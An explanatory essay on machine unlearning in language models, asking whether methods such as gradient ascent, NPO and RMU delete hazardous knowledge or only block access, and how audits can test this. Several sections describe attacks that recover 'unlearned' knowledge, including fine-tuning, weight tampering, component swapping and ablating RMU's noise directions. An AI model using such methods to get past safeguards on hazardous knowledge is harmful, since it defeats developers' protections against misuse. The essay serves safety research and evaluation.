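# Does unlearning a concept delete what a model knows, or only block access to it?

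## What it can mean for a model to forget a concept

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, some chosen knowledge. Much of the early work aimed to protect privacy by removing a person's data from a model. More recently, developers have tried it on whole subjects, mostly ones where specialised knowledge could help somebody make a weapon or break into computers. If the procedure works at all, the model stops answering questions about the concept. The specialised knowledge behind those answers may be gone, or it may still be in the model, which either can't access it or accesses it without putting it into words.

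*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives a common definition that covers all of these cases, which is that the changed system should no longer "exhibit or retain" the knowledge. These are separate requirements, because a model can retain a fact it no longer exhibits. Understanding how this can happen requires a rough picture of how a language model stores and retrieves facts.

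### How a language model recalls a fact

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. It sends these lists through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model from Meta. The list for a piece of text at a given layer is its hidden state. Each layer reads the hidden state and adds something to it, which Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write as

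$$x^{\ell} = x^{\ell-1} + a^{\ell} + m^{\ell}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the hidden state of one token after layer $\ell$. The term $a^{\ell}$ comes from attention, which carries information from earlier tokens, and $m^{\ell}$ comes from the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately.

An MLP consists of thousands of neurons. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron as a pair of vectors. One detects a pattern in the incoming hidden state, and the other is what the neuron writes back when the pattern is present. After the last layer, the model turns the last token's hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary and uses those probabilities to choose the next token.

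The neurons' vectors are part of the model's weights, the numbers that training sets and that stay fixed while the model answers. A fact therefore stays in the weights between questions. When someone asks about it, it appears in the hidden states, which last only as long as the computation.

Geva and colleagues traced how two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". First, the early layers load many facts about the subject onto its last token. Then information about the relation ("is owned by") moves to the end of the prompt. Finally, attention in the upper layers uses the relation to extract the right attribute from the subject's representation. To find out which parts do the loading, the researchers zeroed the contributions of ten consecutive layers at a time in GPT-2. Without the early MLPs, the share of subject-related words they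 could read off the hidden state fell by about 88%; without attention, it fell by less than 30%. The account describes typical facts but not all of them, since the last step occurred as described in only 68.2% of GPT-2's answers.

Newer work casts doubt on the idea that each fact is stored at a specific place in those early MLPs. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) took 2,000 facts for each of two models and looked for a path, meaning a minimal set of layers that the subject has to pass through for the model to give the right answer. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they passed the hidden state for Merkel through the layers under test and gave all the layers in between the hidden state for Bill Gates, so that the skipped layers could contribute nothing useful. If the model still answered "German",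 it did not need the skipped layers. The average path had 5.91 steps in Llama 3.1 8B and 7.97 in Qwen3 8B, counting the token's initial embedding, and many paths skipped layers.

For about four in five facts, Hochman and colleagues also found a second path, longer and deeper in the model. They caution that the model can use these backup paths when an experimenter forces it to, but nobody knows whether it does so in an ordinary run, and the paths may be leftovers of training. This caveat is serious for a theory of recall but matters less for unlearning, because someone who wants a fact back can force the model to use a backup path. Other researchers had already found that when they disable one layer, later layers increase their contributions and partly restore the original output. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) takes this as a sign that several pathways lead to the same fact.

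*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) describes superposition, the finding that models represent far more features than they have neurons and so spread each feature over many neurons. A fact therefore depends on many weights, each of which probably serves many other facts too. This helps explain why, as *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports, "forgotten" knowledge comes back under editing or further training, while more aggressive unlearning damages abilities it wasn't meant to affect.

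In the neighbouring field of model editing, researchers rewrite single facts instead of removing them. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports that an edit's success is "essentially unrelated" to where causal tracing, a standard method for locating facts, places the fact. Hochman and colleagues suggest this is because an edit succeeds if it changes any step that the computation needs, wherever the fact is stored. If they are right, a changed answer is poor evidence that the edit affected the stored fact.

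### Three outcomes and a mite

An unlearning procedure starts from two collections of texts or questions. The forget set holds what should go, and the retain set holds what should stay. The developer then trains the model further, so that it gets worse on the forget set and stays as it was on the retain set. (How particular methods do this is the subject of a later section.)

Suppose a developer wants a model to forget varroa, a parasitic mite that lives on honeybees. This is a hypothetical example that nobody has run. The forget set contains texts about varroa, and the retain set covers the rest of beekeeping, including swarming, winter feeding and other diseases. The specialised knowledge behind the concept is a treatment schedule for temperate climates. The beekeeper treats once in late summer, after taking off the honey, and again in midwinter, when the colony has no brood and the mites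 have no sealed cells to hide in. Before unlearning, the model gives this schedule when asked how to treat varroa. Afterwards, it replies that it can't help. At least three quite different changes could produce that reply.

With **blocked output**, the name "varroa" still triggers recall. The early layers retrieve the facts about the mite and the schedule forms in the hidden states, but a change in the late layers then steers the output towards a refusal or a vague remark about hive hygiene. The rest of the computation is unchanged, so the schedule can still be read from the hidden states, and undoing the late change would restore it to the output. Describing the mite without naming it may or may not avoid the block, depending on what triggers it.

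**Cut link.** The model no longer recognises the name "Varroa" and responds to it much as it would to an invented word. The name doesn't bring the treatment schedule into the hidden states either, because the loading step never happens. But the weights still hold the schedule. If a beekeeper asks about a flat, reddish-brown mite the size of a pinhead that clings to adult bees and breeds in sealed brood cells, the model gives the late-summer and midwinter treatments in full. An inspector who asked only by name would wrongly conclude that the model had lost the schedule, even with full access to its hidden states.

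**Deleted knowledge** is knowledge that no route can recover. Neither the name nor the description gets the model to produce the schedule, the hidden states hold no trace of it after either prompt, and a little further training on other facts about the mite does not bring it back. Because nobody can try every route, a claim of deletion covers only the routes that somebody has tried.

Researchers often say "suppression" for blocked output and cut link together, as against deletion.

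Yona and colleagues have produced something close to the cut link in a real model. They searched for single neurons that respond to one person or place across many different prompts, then changed those neurons' activations while the model was running. When they flipped the sign of the Barack Obama neuron's activation in Qwen2.5-7B and tripled its size, a score for recall of facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. The effect held for 131 of the 200 entities they tried. In a reverse test, they replaced the name in a question with the letter X, gave X the hidden state of an average entity, and activated the neuron for the person or place in question. On questions that the model could answer with the name present, the start of a correct answer was among its five most likely continuations 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they activated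 a different entity's neuron.

So in this model, many entities have something like an access point, and blocking it leaves the facts about them intact. But the intervention is reversible and doesn't change the weights, so it is not unlearning. The effects were also weaker in the other six models.

Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Answers*, similarly distinguish "routing", the information that points later layers to a piece of knowledge, from "content", the knowledge itself. They asked a small Qwen model which continent a country is in and reversed a part of the hidden state that specified the country, after excluding the part that, by their measure, carried the continent. This changed both the answer and the continent information that formed in later layers. The pattern varied across model families, though, and in a related test Llama showed no sustained range of layers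 where routing had such an effect. A model could therefore lose the link to a piece of knowledge, but how easily this happens probably depends on the model.

Real cases will also be messier than the mite example. A model may lose the schedule as a stored fact and still work it out. It can infer half the schedule if it still knows that the mites breed only in sealed brood, that a colony in midwinter has none, and that common treatments do not get through the wax caps. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) mainly criticizes existing methods for targeting facts one by one and leaving intact the related knowledge from which a model can rebuild them. Barez and colleagues raise the same worry about dangerous subjects, where a model may recombine harmless facts. By the definition used here, the knowledge has not been deleted from such a model, because the model can still work it out.

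The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) uses a different scale, which runs from behavioural suppression through weakened knowledge to true forgetting. "Weakened knowledge" describes how much is left, whereas a cut link describes which part of the route has broken. A model could well show all three outcomes for different facts about the same mite.

### Hazardous knowledge and open weights

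Most work on unlearning dangerous subjects uses one benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which is meant to measure hazardous knowledge in a model and give researchers a common test for methods that try to remove it. The published version has 3,668 multiple-choice questions (Li, Pan and colleagues, *The WMDP Benchmark*, 2024). *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) gives the split as roughly 1,270 in biology, 1,990 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. A post on the project by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, also titled *The WMDP Benchmark*, counts 4,157 questions. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and the Center brought them together with the help of Scale AI, a data company.

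Li and colleagues deliberately chose questions about knowledge that precedes, is adjacent to or forms a component of the dangerous material, and they filtered out anything sensitive. A score is therefore only an indirect measure of danger, which is why the name includes "proxy". A low score after unlearning is also equally consistent with a blocked output, a cut link and a deletion. Li and colleagues recognized at least part of this problem. They note that an unlearned model "may still retain hazardous knowledge, but refuse to answer", and they looked inside their own models for that reason.

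For hazardous knowledge, whether unlearning was worth doing depends on whether it deleted the knowledge or only blocked access to it. Developers already train models to refuse harmful requests, and users find prompts that get around the refusals. Li and colleagues argue for unlearning on the grounds that a model without the knowledge cannot reveal it even when such a prompt succeeds. That argument holds only if the knowledge is deleted. If the output is merely blocked, the developer has added another refusal, possibly a sturdier one. For some private data, it is arguably enough to break the link between the data and the person, since a phone number that can't be traced to its owner is of little use. Breaking the link between a dangerous procedure and its name protects less, because the procedure still works and a person who wants it can usually describe what they are after.

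Who holds the weights matters as much. Li and colleagues had in mind companies that keep a model on their own servers, where outsiders see only its answers and the company can watch for misuse and fix what it missed. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and alter them. Users can read the hidden states, switch neurons on and off, and train the model further, and the developer cannot take the copies back. Barez and colleagues cite several groups that extracted "unlearned" knowledge from a model's internals, and more that restored it by training the model further on a few examples. On the ladder in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, behavioural suppression works only against people who can only send ordinary prompts. Resisting people who have the weights requires true forgetting, which the survey lists as an open challenge.

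## Deciding what claim of forgetting to test

"The model has forgotten varroa" could mean that the model no longer reproduces a particular beekeeping manual, that people who ask it for a treatment schedule don't get one, or that nobody who downloads the weights could recover the schedule. One of these claims can be true of a model while another is false. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) gives a small example. The experimenters edited a model so that it stopped completing a memorised secret, then trained it further in two ways. After fifty steps on background text from the same domain, without the secret, the probability of the secret was still below 0.3%. A single step on the secret itself brought the probability back above 90%. The edit therefore survived incidental training but didn't delete the secret. A probe (a small classifier that reads hidden states) provides better evidence of this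 than the retraining, which could have taught the model the secret afresh. The probe still detected the secret perfectly in the edited model.

Before testing, an auditor therefore has to decide what knowledge is supposed to be gone, what access to the model someone looking for it has, what to compare the model with, and what result would refute the claim.

### What is supposed to be gone

The target can be a set of texts, some facts, a concept or a capability, and it gets harder to specify in roughly that order. Barez and colleagues explain that this is because some targets are harder to trace to particular training documents. A developer can point to a training document, but general knowledge comes from many documents, and a capability arises from a combination of basic skills rather than from any particular document. In the invented varroa case, the texts are the beekeeping manuals and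 the facts are the two treatment dates. The concept is everything the model associates with the mite, and the capability is planning a treatment for a parasite from its life cycle.

Making a model forget the texts doesn't guarantee that it forgets the concept. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. The training data contains no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it does include people's photographs from places such as Disney World, so the model can draw something very like him. To be sure of removing Spider-Man, a developer might exclude comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue and the human form, but the model would then also lose much that has nothing to do with him.

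### Who is looking for it, and with what access

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* uses three levels of access from computer security. A black-box adversary can only send prompts, and a white-box adversary has the weights and everything the model computes. In the survey's definition, a gray-box adversary can send prompts, knows details such as the model's architecture or the unlearning procedure, and can also retrain the model on small datasets. For an audit, it is clearer to define gray-box access as the use of a fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a model further on their own data without receiving the weights.

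The choice of claim can reverse the conclusion about whether a model has forgotten something. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight methods to unlearn hazardous biology in Llama 3 8B, then tested the resulting models with five prompt attacks and six attacks that altered hidden states or weights. The original model scored 70% on the biology questions in WMDP, where guessing gives 25%. Representation rerouting, the method with the best overall score, lowered that to 26%. The most successful prompt attack raised it only to 28%, but the most successful attack on the model's internals raised it to 66%. The claim that this model has forgotten the biology is therefore nearly true if it covers only people typing questions, at least against those five attacks, but someone with the weights could recover most of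 the knowledge.

A developer who offers a fine-tuning service can still intervene after a customer trains the model. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) considers a developer who repeats the unlearning on each fine-tuned model, and examines how efficiently this can be done. The claim being tested then concerns the service as a whole. A model that relearns quickly might be acceptable within such a service, though it would fail if released for download.

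What the attacker already knows also matters. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, distinguish attacks by people who lack the unlearned information from relearning attacks, which aim to make the model useful again with limited resources. Someone who has the information can always teach it to the model again, so a test can only measure the resources this takes. The "gold standard" in Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is that restoring a capability should take about as many resources as creating it in a model that never had it.

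### What to compare with, and what would refute the claim

An accuracy of 31% means little without baselines. Chance is the score expected from guessing, and the original model's score shows how much accuracy unlearning could remove. A reference model, a comparable one that never trained on the forget set, shows how a model scores without the knowledge. That score can differ from chance. Deeb and Roger invented names and birth years, trained an ordinary model on some of them, and tested it on the rest. The model could not have known any of the answers, yet its best score was 31.2%, probably in part because they kept the highest result from many training settings. The questions had four options, so comparing that score with the 25% expected from chance would wrongly suggest about six points of hidden knowledge.

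Some tests also put knowledge into the model. In a soft-token attack, an experimenter optimises the lists of numbers that the model receives in place of words until it gives the desired answer. *SoK*, a review of the field (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), cites a finding that such attacks can extract answers the model has never seen. The only way to detect this kind of false alarm is to run the same attack on a model without the knowledge.

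Comparing an unlearned model with a reference model also has problems. Someone has to decide what to leave out of the reference model's training data, and Bogen and colleagues ask whether excluding Spider-Man should mean excluding photographs of people in Halloween costumes. They add that two models trained on the same data can behave differently, so a difference from the reference doesn't by itself show that unlearning failed. The results can also be hard to interpret. *UNO* (2025) briefly retrained unlearned image generators on the class of images they were meant to forget, and did the same to a reference model that had never seen the class. On handwritten digits, every unlearned model learned less of the class than the reference did, while on celebrity faces every one learned more, though each figure comes from a single run. The face results suggest that some knowledge remained after unlearning.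 The digit results are less clear, because a model that learns a class more slowly than one that has never seen it has probably acquired some resistance to learning it, which isn't the same as lacking the knowledge.

Finally, the auditor should decide in advance what result would count against the claim. The survey *Generative Model Unlearning* (2025) ranks the evidence. Direct questions are the minimum, and a model that still answers them has not even suppressed the target. Altered questions test whether the suppression holds when the target is approached in other ways. Recovery attempts, including prompt searches and light retraining, test whether the information can still be recovered from the model. If a model passes only the direct questions, the results support only the narrowest claim of forgetting.

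Some tests can't refute a claim of forgetting. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) varied the optimizer, the rule that turns training errors into changes to the weights. With one common optimizer, no model recovered any of the knowledge, and with another, all the models lost their general abilities. The paper concludes that a setting where no model's recovery score rises by at least 0.10 provides no evidence about robustness. An auditor can guard against this by first trying the test on a model known to still hold the knowledge, as Deeb and Roger did with one they had built to hide facts it knew.

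### Two scales of forgetting

Published scales of forgetting differ in what they measure. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey, grades the results of unlearning and assigns each threat the lowest grade that would be a meaningful defence. On its scale, suppression is enough to stop a model from reciting copyrighted text, personal data requires attenuation (weakened knowledge), and hazardous knowledge requires true forgetting.

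Ren and colleagues instead classify methods by their intended effect. Removal-intended methods are meant to erase knowledge from the weights, mostly by running training in reverse on the forget set. Suppression-intended methods are meant to control what the model outputs, even though the knowledge may remain, for instance by training it to reply "I don't know". This classification helps readers interpret a developer's claim but, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge, is little help in judging whether the claim is true. On their reading of the evidence, reversed training mostly produces suppression too. The model still distinguishes the forget set from other material, and including forget-set material in a prompt triggers bad answers, even to an unrelated question in the same prompt.

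The two scales also lead to different advice on dangerous subjects. Ren and colleagues suggest that filtering harmful knowledge may need only suppression, while the cyber-defence survey requires true forgetting. The survey covers adversaries who may have the weights, while Ren and colleagues consider "expected usage conditions", so much of the disagreement is about what access people have to the model.

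The survey's top grade, which it defines as behaving like a model retrained without the forget set, also has a problem. If a retrained model worked out the midwinter varroa treatment from what it still knows, it would count as having truly forgotten the treatment but would still give the beekeeper the answer.

### Whether suppression is enough

Fabien Roger, with Aghyad Deeb, argues for removing information from the weights. Their definition starts from a question whose answer nobody could guess from general knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Suppose the true answer had been the other year. If unlearning really removes the information, the weights it produces should not be predictably different. In symbols,

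$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

where $Y$ is the answer, $\theta$ the weights after the original training and $U$ the unlearning procedure. $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing tells you about another. Here it must be zero.

The main argument for such a strict standard is that an auditor can't try every prompt, so tests of suppression tend to overestimate how robust a model is. Deeb and Roger cite RMU, a method that disturbs the model's hidden states on hazardous text. It held up well against many automated attacks but then failed against hand-written ones. They can test for removal without finding the right prompt, by retraining the model on some forgotten facts and checking whether it recovers others. In their experiments, this retraining restored accuracy to at least 88% of the original level for facts from pretraining.

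They concede that safety may not strictly require removal, since making information very hard to reach may be enough. Passing their test also doesn't prove removal, because a method could hide each fact in a different part of the model, so that retraining on some facts would not expose the others. The test needs facts that are independent of one another, so it can't be used for a capability such as coding. They advise other researchers to say plainly whether a method is meant to remove information or make it harder to access.

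Bogen and colleagues argue that removing data and preventing outputs are separate aims, not stronger and weaker versions of one. An output filter leaves the data's influence in the model. If the data is removed, the model may still produce similar outputs, either by generalising from what remains or because a user pastes the missing material into the prompt. Either aim can be a legal requirement. In a 2019 case about a request to be forgotten, the European Union's highest court required Google to keep certain results out of view, but not necessarily to delete the underlying data. For a person who never agreed to the use of their data in training, however, a filter does not resolve the complaint. Bogen and colleagues suspect that in many cases preventing outputs is what the parties actually care about.

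These positions conflict less than they appear to because they are about removing different things. Bogen and colleagues are concerned with excluding training examples, which guarantees little about what a model can infer. Deeb and Roger are concerned with removing the answer to a question that can't be guessed. If a model's weights contain no information about that answer, the model can give it only by luck or with the user's help. A model can infer a good deal about a whole concept or capability, so the objection from Bogen and colleagues still applies there. An audit can support a claim of removal only for the specific facts it tested.

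Others think suppression is good enough as long as the developer keeps the weights private. Ren and colleagues say it can take priority over removal where it meets the practical requirements, and Google DeepMind expects in its report that just making a capability harder to restore would reduce risk, particularly for closed models. The results from Che and colleagues partly support this view, because prompts recovered almost nothing after representation rerouting. After another method, though, the best prompt attack raised accuracy from 24% to 38%, so developers would have to show that suppression is enough for each model. The argument also depends on the weights not leaking, and it doesn't apply to open-weight models.

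### The recovered share

Whatever the standard, an audit needs a number for how much knowledge a test brings back. The recovered share is

$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{\text{accuracy after the test} - \text{chance}}{\text{original accuracy} - \text{chance}}$$

In a hypothetical case with four-option questions, chance is 25%. The original model scores 60%, and the unlearned model scores 53% after the test. The raw ratio is 53/60, or 88%. Subtracting chance from both scores gives a recovered share of 28/35, or 80%.

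Papers report either figure, often under the same name, "recovery rate". Deeb and Roger's 88% is a raw ratio. They divide by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining, so that practice with the question format doesn't count as recovery. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) also normalises to the original model's performance. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) measures from where the unlearned model started, so 0 means the test recovered nothing. Other papers give the rise in percentage points. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) warns that this rise is hard to interpret when models start from different accuracies.

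The choice of claim matters most when the model recovers little of the knowledge. The table extends the constructed case with two assumed scores, 30% for the model immediately after unlearning and 31% for a reference model after the same test.

| Measure | Model ends at 53% | Model ends at 31% |
|---|---|---|
| Raw ratio | 88% | 52% |
| Recovered share, against chance | 80% | 17% |
| Measured from the unlearned score | 77% | 3% |
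| Recovered share, against the reference model | 76% | 0% |

A model that knows no more than the reference still has a raw ratio of 52%. Something similar happens with real figures. One model that Che and colleagues tested, which its developers had trained to resist tampering, reached 36% after the best attack, against an original 70%. That is a raw ratio of 51% but a recovered share of 24%. (The model also struggled to write fluently, so the low share is no great success.)

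The recovered share has a weakness too, because incomplete unlearning raises it before any test begins. In the constructed case, the model's 30% after unlearning already amounts to a share of 14%, so an audit should also report the figure from before the test.

A reference model's score should replace chance in both places in the formula whenever a model without the knowledge would beat chance. This happens when general knowledge rules out some of the answer options, or when the model can learn something from the test itself, as it can from retraining and soft-token attacks. A reference score is also the better baseline for open-ended questions, which have no fixed rate of lucky guesses. The reference model has to go through exactly the same test, including the same search for the best settings, or the subtraction won't remove everything learned from the test.

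## How unlearning methods change a model

Most unlearning methods train a model further to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from what the developer wants. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) groups these methods by whether the loss concerns the text a model should produce, the probabilities it gives to possible outputs, or its hidden states. Other methods edit the weights directly, without training. The losses described below depend on what happens while the model processes a text and don't measure what the weights still store, so a method can reach its target and leave the knowledge in place.

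### Making the answer less probable

A language model learns by adjusting its weights so that its training texts become more probable. Gradient ascent does the reverse on the forget set, in the hope of undoing what the model learned from it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, write the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

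where $x$ is a prompt from the forget set, $y$ is the answer to forget, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to that answer. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the forget set. The logarithm falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so training never reaches a minimum. Even after the model has stopped giving an answer, gradient ascent keeps pushing the weights about as hard as before. Zhang and colleagues call the result catastrophic collapse. The model briefly gets closer to one that never saw the forget set, then drifts away and starts producing gibberish.

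Their alternative, negative preference optimization (NPO), adapts a method for training chatbots on human preferences. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected. NPO treats each answer in the forget set as a rejected reply and does without a preferred one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{orig}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

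Here $\pi_{\text{orig}}$ is the model before unlearning, which stays fixed. (Zhang and colleagues call it the reference model, but it has trained on the forget set, so it isn't one in the sense used here.) The fraction is the answer's current probability divided by its original one. The developer chooses $\beta$, a positive number that controls how soon the push to lower the answer's probability weakens. As the answer becomes improbable, the fraction approaches zero and the loss approaches its lower bound, which is also zero.

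For each example, the push on the weights is the gradient ascent push multiplied by

$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{\beta} + \pi_{\text{orig}}(y \mid x)^{\beta}}$$

At the start, the two probabilities are equal and $W$ is 1. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and unlearning has lowered the model's probability for the late-summer varroa treatment from 60% to 0.6%. $W$ is then about 0.02, so NPO has almost stopped lowering that probability. If $\beta$ is close to zero, $W$ stays near 1 and NPO behaves like gradient ascent.

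Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on TOFU, a benchmark with 200 invented authors and 20 questions about each. They trained Llama 2 7B on all the authors, then tried to make it forget 10% of them. Only NPO combined with ordinary training on the other 90% both kept most of the model's general ability and passed their test of forgetting. A method passes if a statistical comparison finds no clear difference between the model's outputs and those of a model never trained on the forgotten authors. The model that passed answered questions about those authors in fluent sentences of the usual form, but with the wrong facts.

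A model can reach a low loss by giving fluent, wrong answers. Both losses depend on the weights only through $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the probability of a particular string of words. Deleting the fact, cutting a link to it or blocking the output would all lower that probability. Training favors the changes that reduce the loss fastest, and there is no particular reason for these to erase the fact. Blocking the output seems the most likely result, because the late layers affect the output most directly.

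If unlearning mostly penalises particular words, the model should do better when it can answer in different words. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, tested this on facts about famous people such as Stephen King. In Llama 3 8B, gradient ascent reduced the probability of the correct answer by 49% when the model had to fill in a blank, but by only 20% when it had to give the letter of a multiple-choice option. When they asked it to spell out its answer character by character, which uses different tokens, the reduction shrank from 42% to 15%. The figures for NPO were similar. Recognising an answer in a list is easier than producing it, so weakened knowledge could also explain the multiple-choice result. The spelling result is harder to explain that way, since the question is the same. But the spelling result did not hold in Mistral 7B, where NPO reduced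 the probability of spelled-out answers by 80%. The reduction was also 72% for people the model was supposed to remember, so NPO had probably damaged its ability to spell out answers in general.

### Swapping the original parts back in

Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested whether unlearning changes the facts a model stores or how it retrieves them. They treat value vectors, the vectors that MLP neurons write into the hidden state, as the place where facts are stored. They treat attention and the neurons' coefficients, which measure how strongly each neuron fires, as the means of retrieval. If unlearning had rewritten the stored facts, restoring the original value vectors should bring the answers back. If it had changed retrieval, restoring the original coefficients or attention outputs should work instead.

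They unlearned ten familiar concepts from each of two models, Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B. The concepts came from the ConceptVectors benchmark and included Harry Potter and the Olympic Games. They used two unlearning methods, DPO and Gradient Difference, which is gradient ascent plus a penalty for drifting from the original model on other text. Then they restored one kind of component at a time, in five consecutive layers. Their recovery score is 0 if restoring the component brings the model's next-token scores no closer to the original model's, and 1 if it makes them identical.

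When Hong and colleagues restored the value vectors in an unlearned model, the score stayed below 0.001 whichever layers they chose. Restoring the coefficients in just the last two or three layers raised it to 0.8 or above, and restoring coefficients and attention together raised it past 0.9. In a stricter test that left all other components in their unlearned state, restoring attention alone raised the score to only about 0.08 in Llama and 0.2 in OLMo, while restoring the late coefficients still raised it to about 0.8. They conclude that fine-tuning changes how a model retrieves knowledge but leaves the stored knowledge essentially unmodified.

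The experiment is better evidence about retrieval than about storage. The restored coefficients come from the original model's run on the same question. By the last layers, that model has already retrieved the answer, so its coefficients partly encode it, and a high score doesn't show that the unlearned model could still have retrieved it. The score also doesn't show where the change began, because late coefficients depend on every earlier layer and a disruption in the early layers would alter them too. Restoring value vectors five layers at a time could also miss damage spread across the whole network. Deeb and Roger's retraining experiments, which brought back facts that weren't in the retraining data, are stronger evidence that the knowledge is still there. These limits also matter for *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026), which proposes this kind of swap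 as a way to measure how deep unlearning goes.

Hong and colleagues also found that as a model's replies about the target concept moved away from its original replies, its replies to unrelated questions did too. They tested four methods, including NPO, and compared replies with the originals after each round of training. Their measure counts overlapping words, so some of the change may be in style rather than knowledge.

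### Disrupting the hidden states

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), the method that Li and colleagues introduced together with WMDP, ignores the output and works on hidden states at one fairly early layer, $\ell$. Its forget loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t \in x_f} \left\| M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u} \right\|_2^2\right]$$

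where $x_f$ is a text from the forget set with $L_f$ tokens, and $M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ is the hidden state that the model under training computes for token $t$ at layer $\ell$. The vector $\mathbf{u}$ is a random direction of length 1, drawn once and then kept fixed, and $c$ is a number that makes it long. The loss is small when every token of a forget text produces roughly the same large, meaningless hidden state. Li and colleagues' experiments suggested that it was mainly the size of these states that made them hard for later layers to process.

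The retain loss keeps other texts as they were:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t \in x_r} \left\| M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t) \right\|_2^2\right]$$

Here $x_r$ is a retain text with $L_r$ tokens, and $M_{\text{frozen}}(t)$ is the original model's hidden state for the same token. Training minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$, where $\alpha$ sets the weight on the retain loss.

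In practice, the training changes weights only in layer $\ell$ and the two layers before it. The other layers keep whatever they stored, so the effect should be something like a cut link, in which the later layers still hold their share of the facts but receive noise instead of the signal that would retrieve them. Unlike in the varroa example, a description of the mite would probably trigger the noise just as its name would, because RMU's forget texts cover a whole subject.

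Li and colleagues built the forget set from biology papers and from documents on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and used Wikipedia text as the retain set. They left chemistry out because they weren't sure the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities. The table gives their 2024 results in percent correct, before and after unlearning. MMLU is a test of general knowledge in 57 subjects, and guessing at random again gives 25%.

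| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

The overall MMLU score fell only slightly, but scores fell sharply in virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the target. Li and colleagues attribute this to the retain set, because general Wikipedia text doesn't indicate which biology knowledge the model should keep.

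The Zephyr result has held up. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that accuracy on the biology questions fell from 64.7% to 28.8%. But the method may not work as well on newer and larger models. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), accuracy on the biology to be forgotten after RMU was 27.4% for Zephyr and 83.0% for Qwen3-32B. The failure on Qwen3-32B may be due as much to the settings as to the method, but developers can't assume that scores from 2024 apply to current models.

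Li and colleagues trained linear probes on the hidden states of models unlearned with RMU, and the probes predicted the answers only slightly better than chance. They took this as a sign that RMU does more than hide the information. But they also conceded that, because RMU changes only three layers, it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal research note from a 2024 training programme for AI safety researchers, largely supports the concession. It compares the public Zephyr RMU model with the original Zephyr on hazardous prompts. The RMU model's hidden states grow much larger at the start of layer 8, where the forget loss applies, and remain quite different from the original ones in later layers. The average difference between the two models' hidden states gives one "junk" direction for biology and another for cybersecurity.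 When the experimenters prevented the RMU model from writing along these two directions, it produced mostly coherent text again and regained about 71% of the accuracy it had lost on biology questions and 45% on cybersecurity questions. Based on Li and colleagues' figures, that would put biology accuracy at about 54%, compared with 63.7% originally.

Unlike the swapped components, two directions can't contain the answers to more than a thousand biology questions, so the recovered answers must come from the unlearned model's own weights. The test also shows that a failed probe is weak evidence of deletion, because a probe finds nothing in a hidden state full of noise even when the weights still hold the fact.

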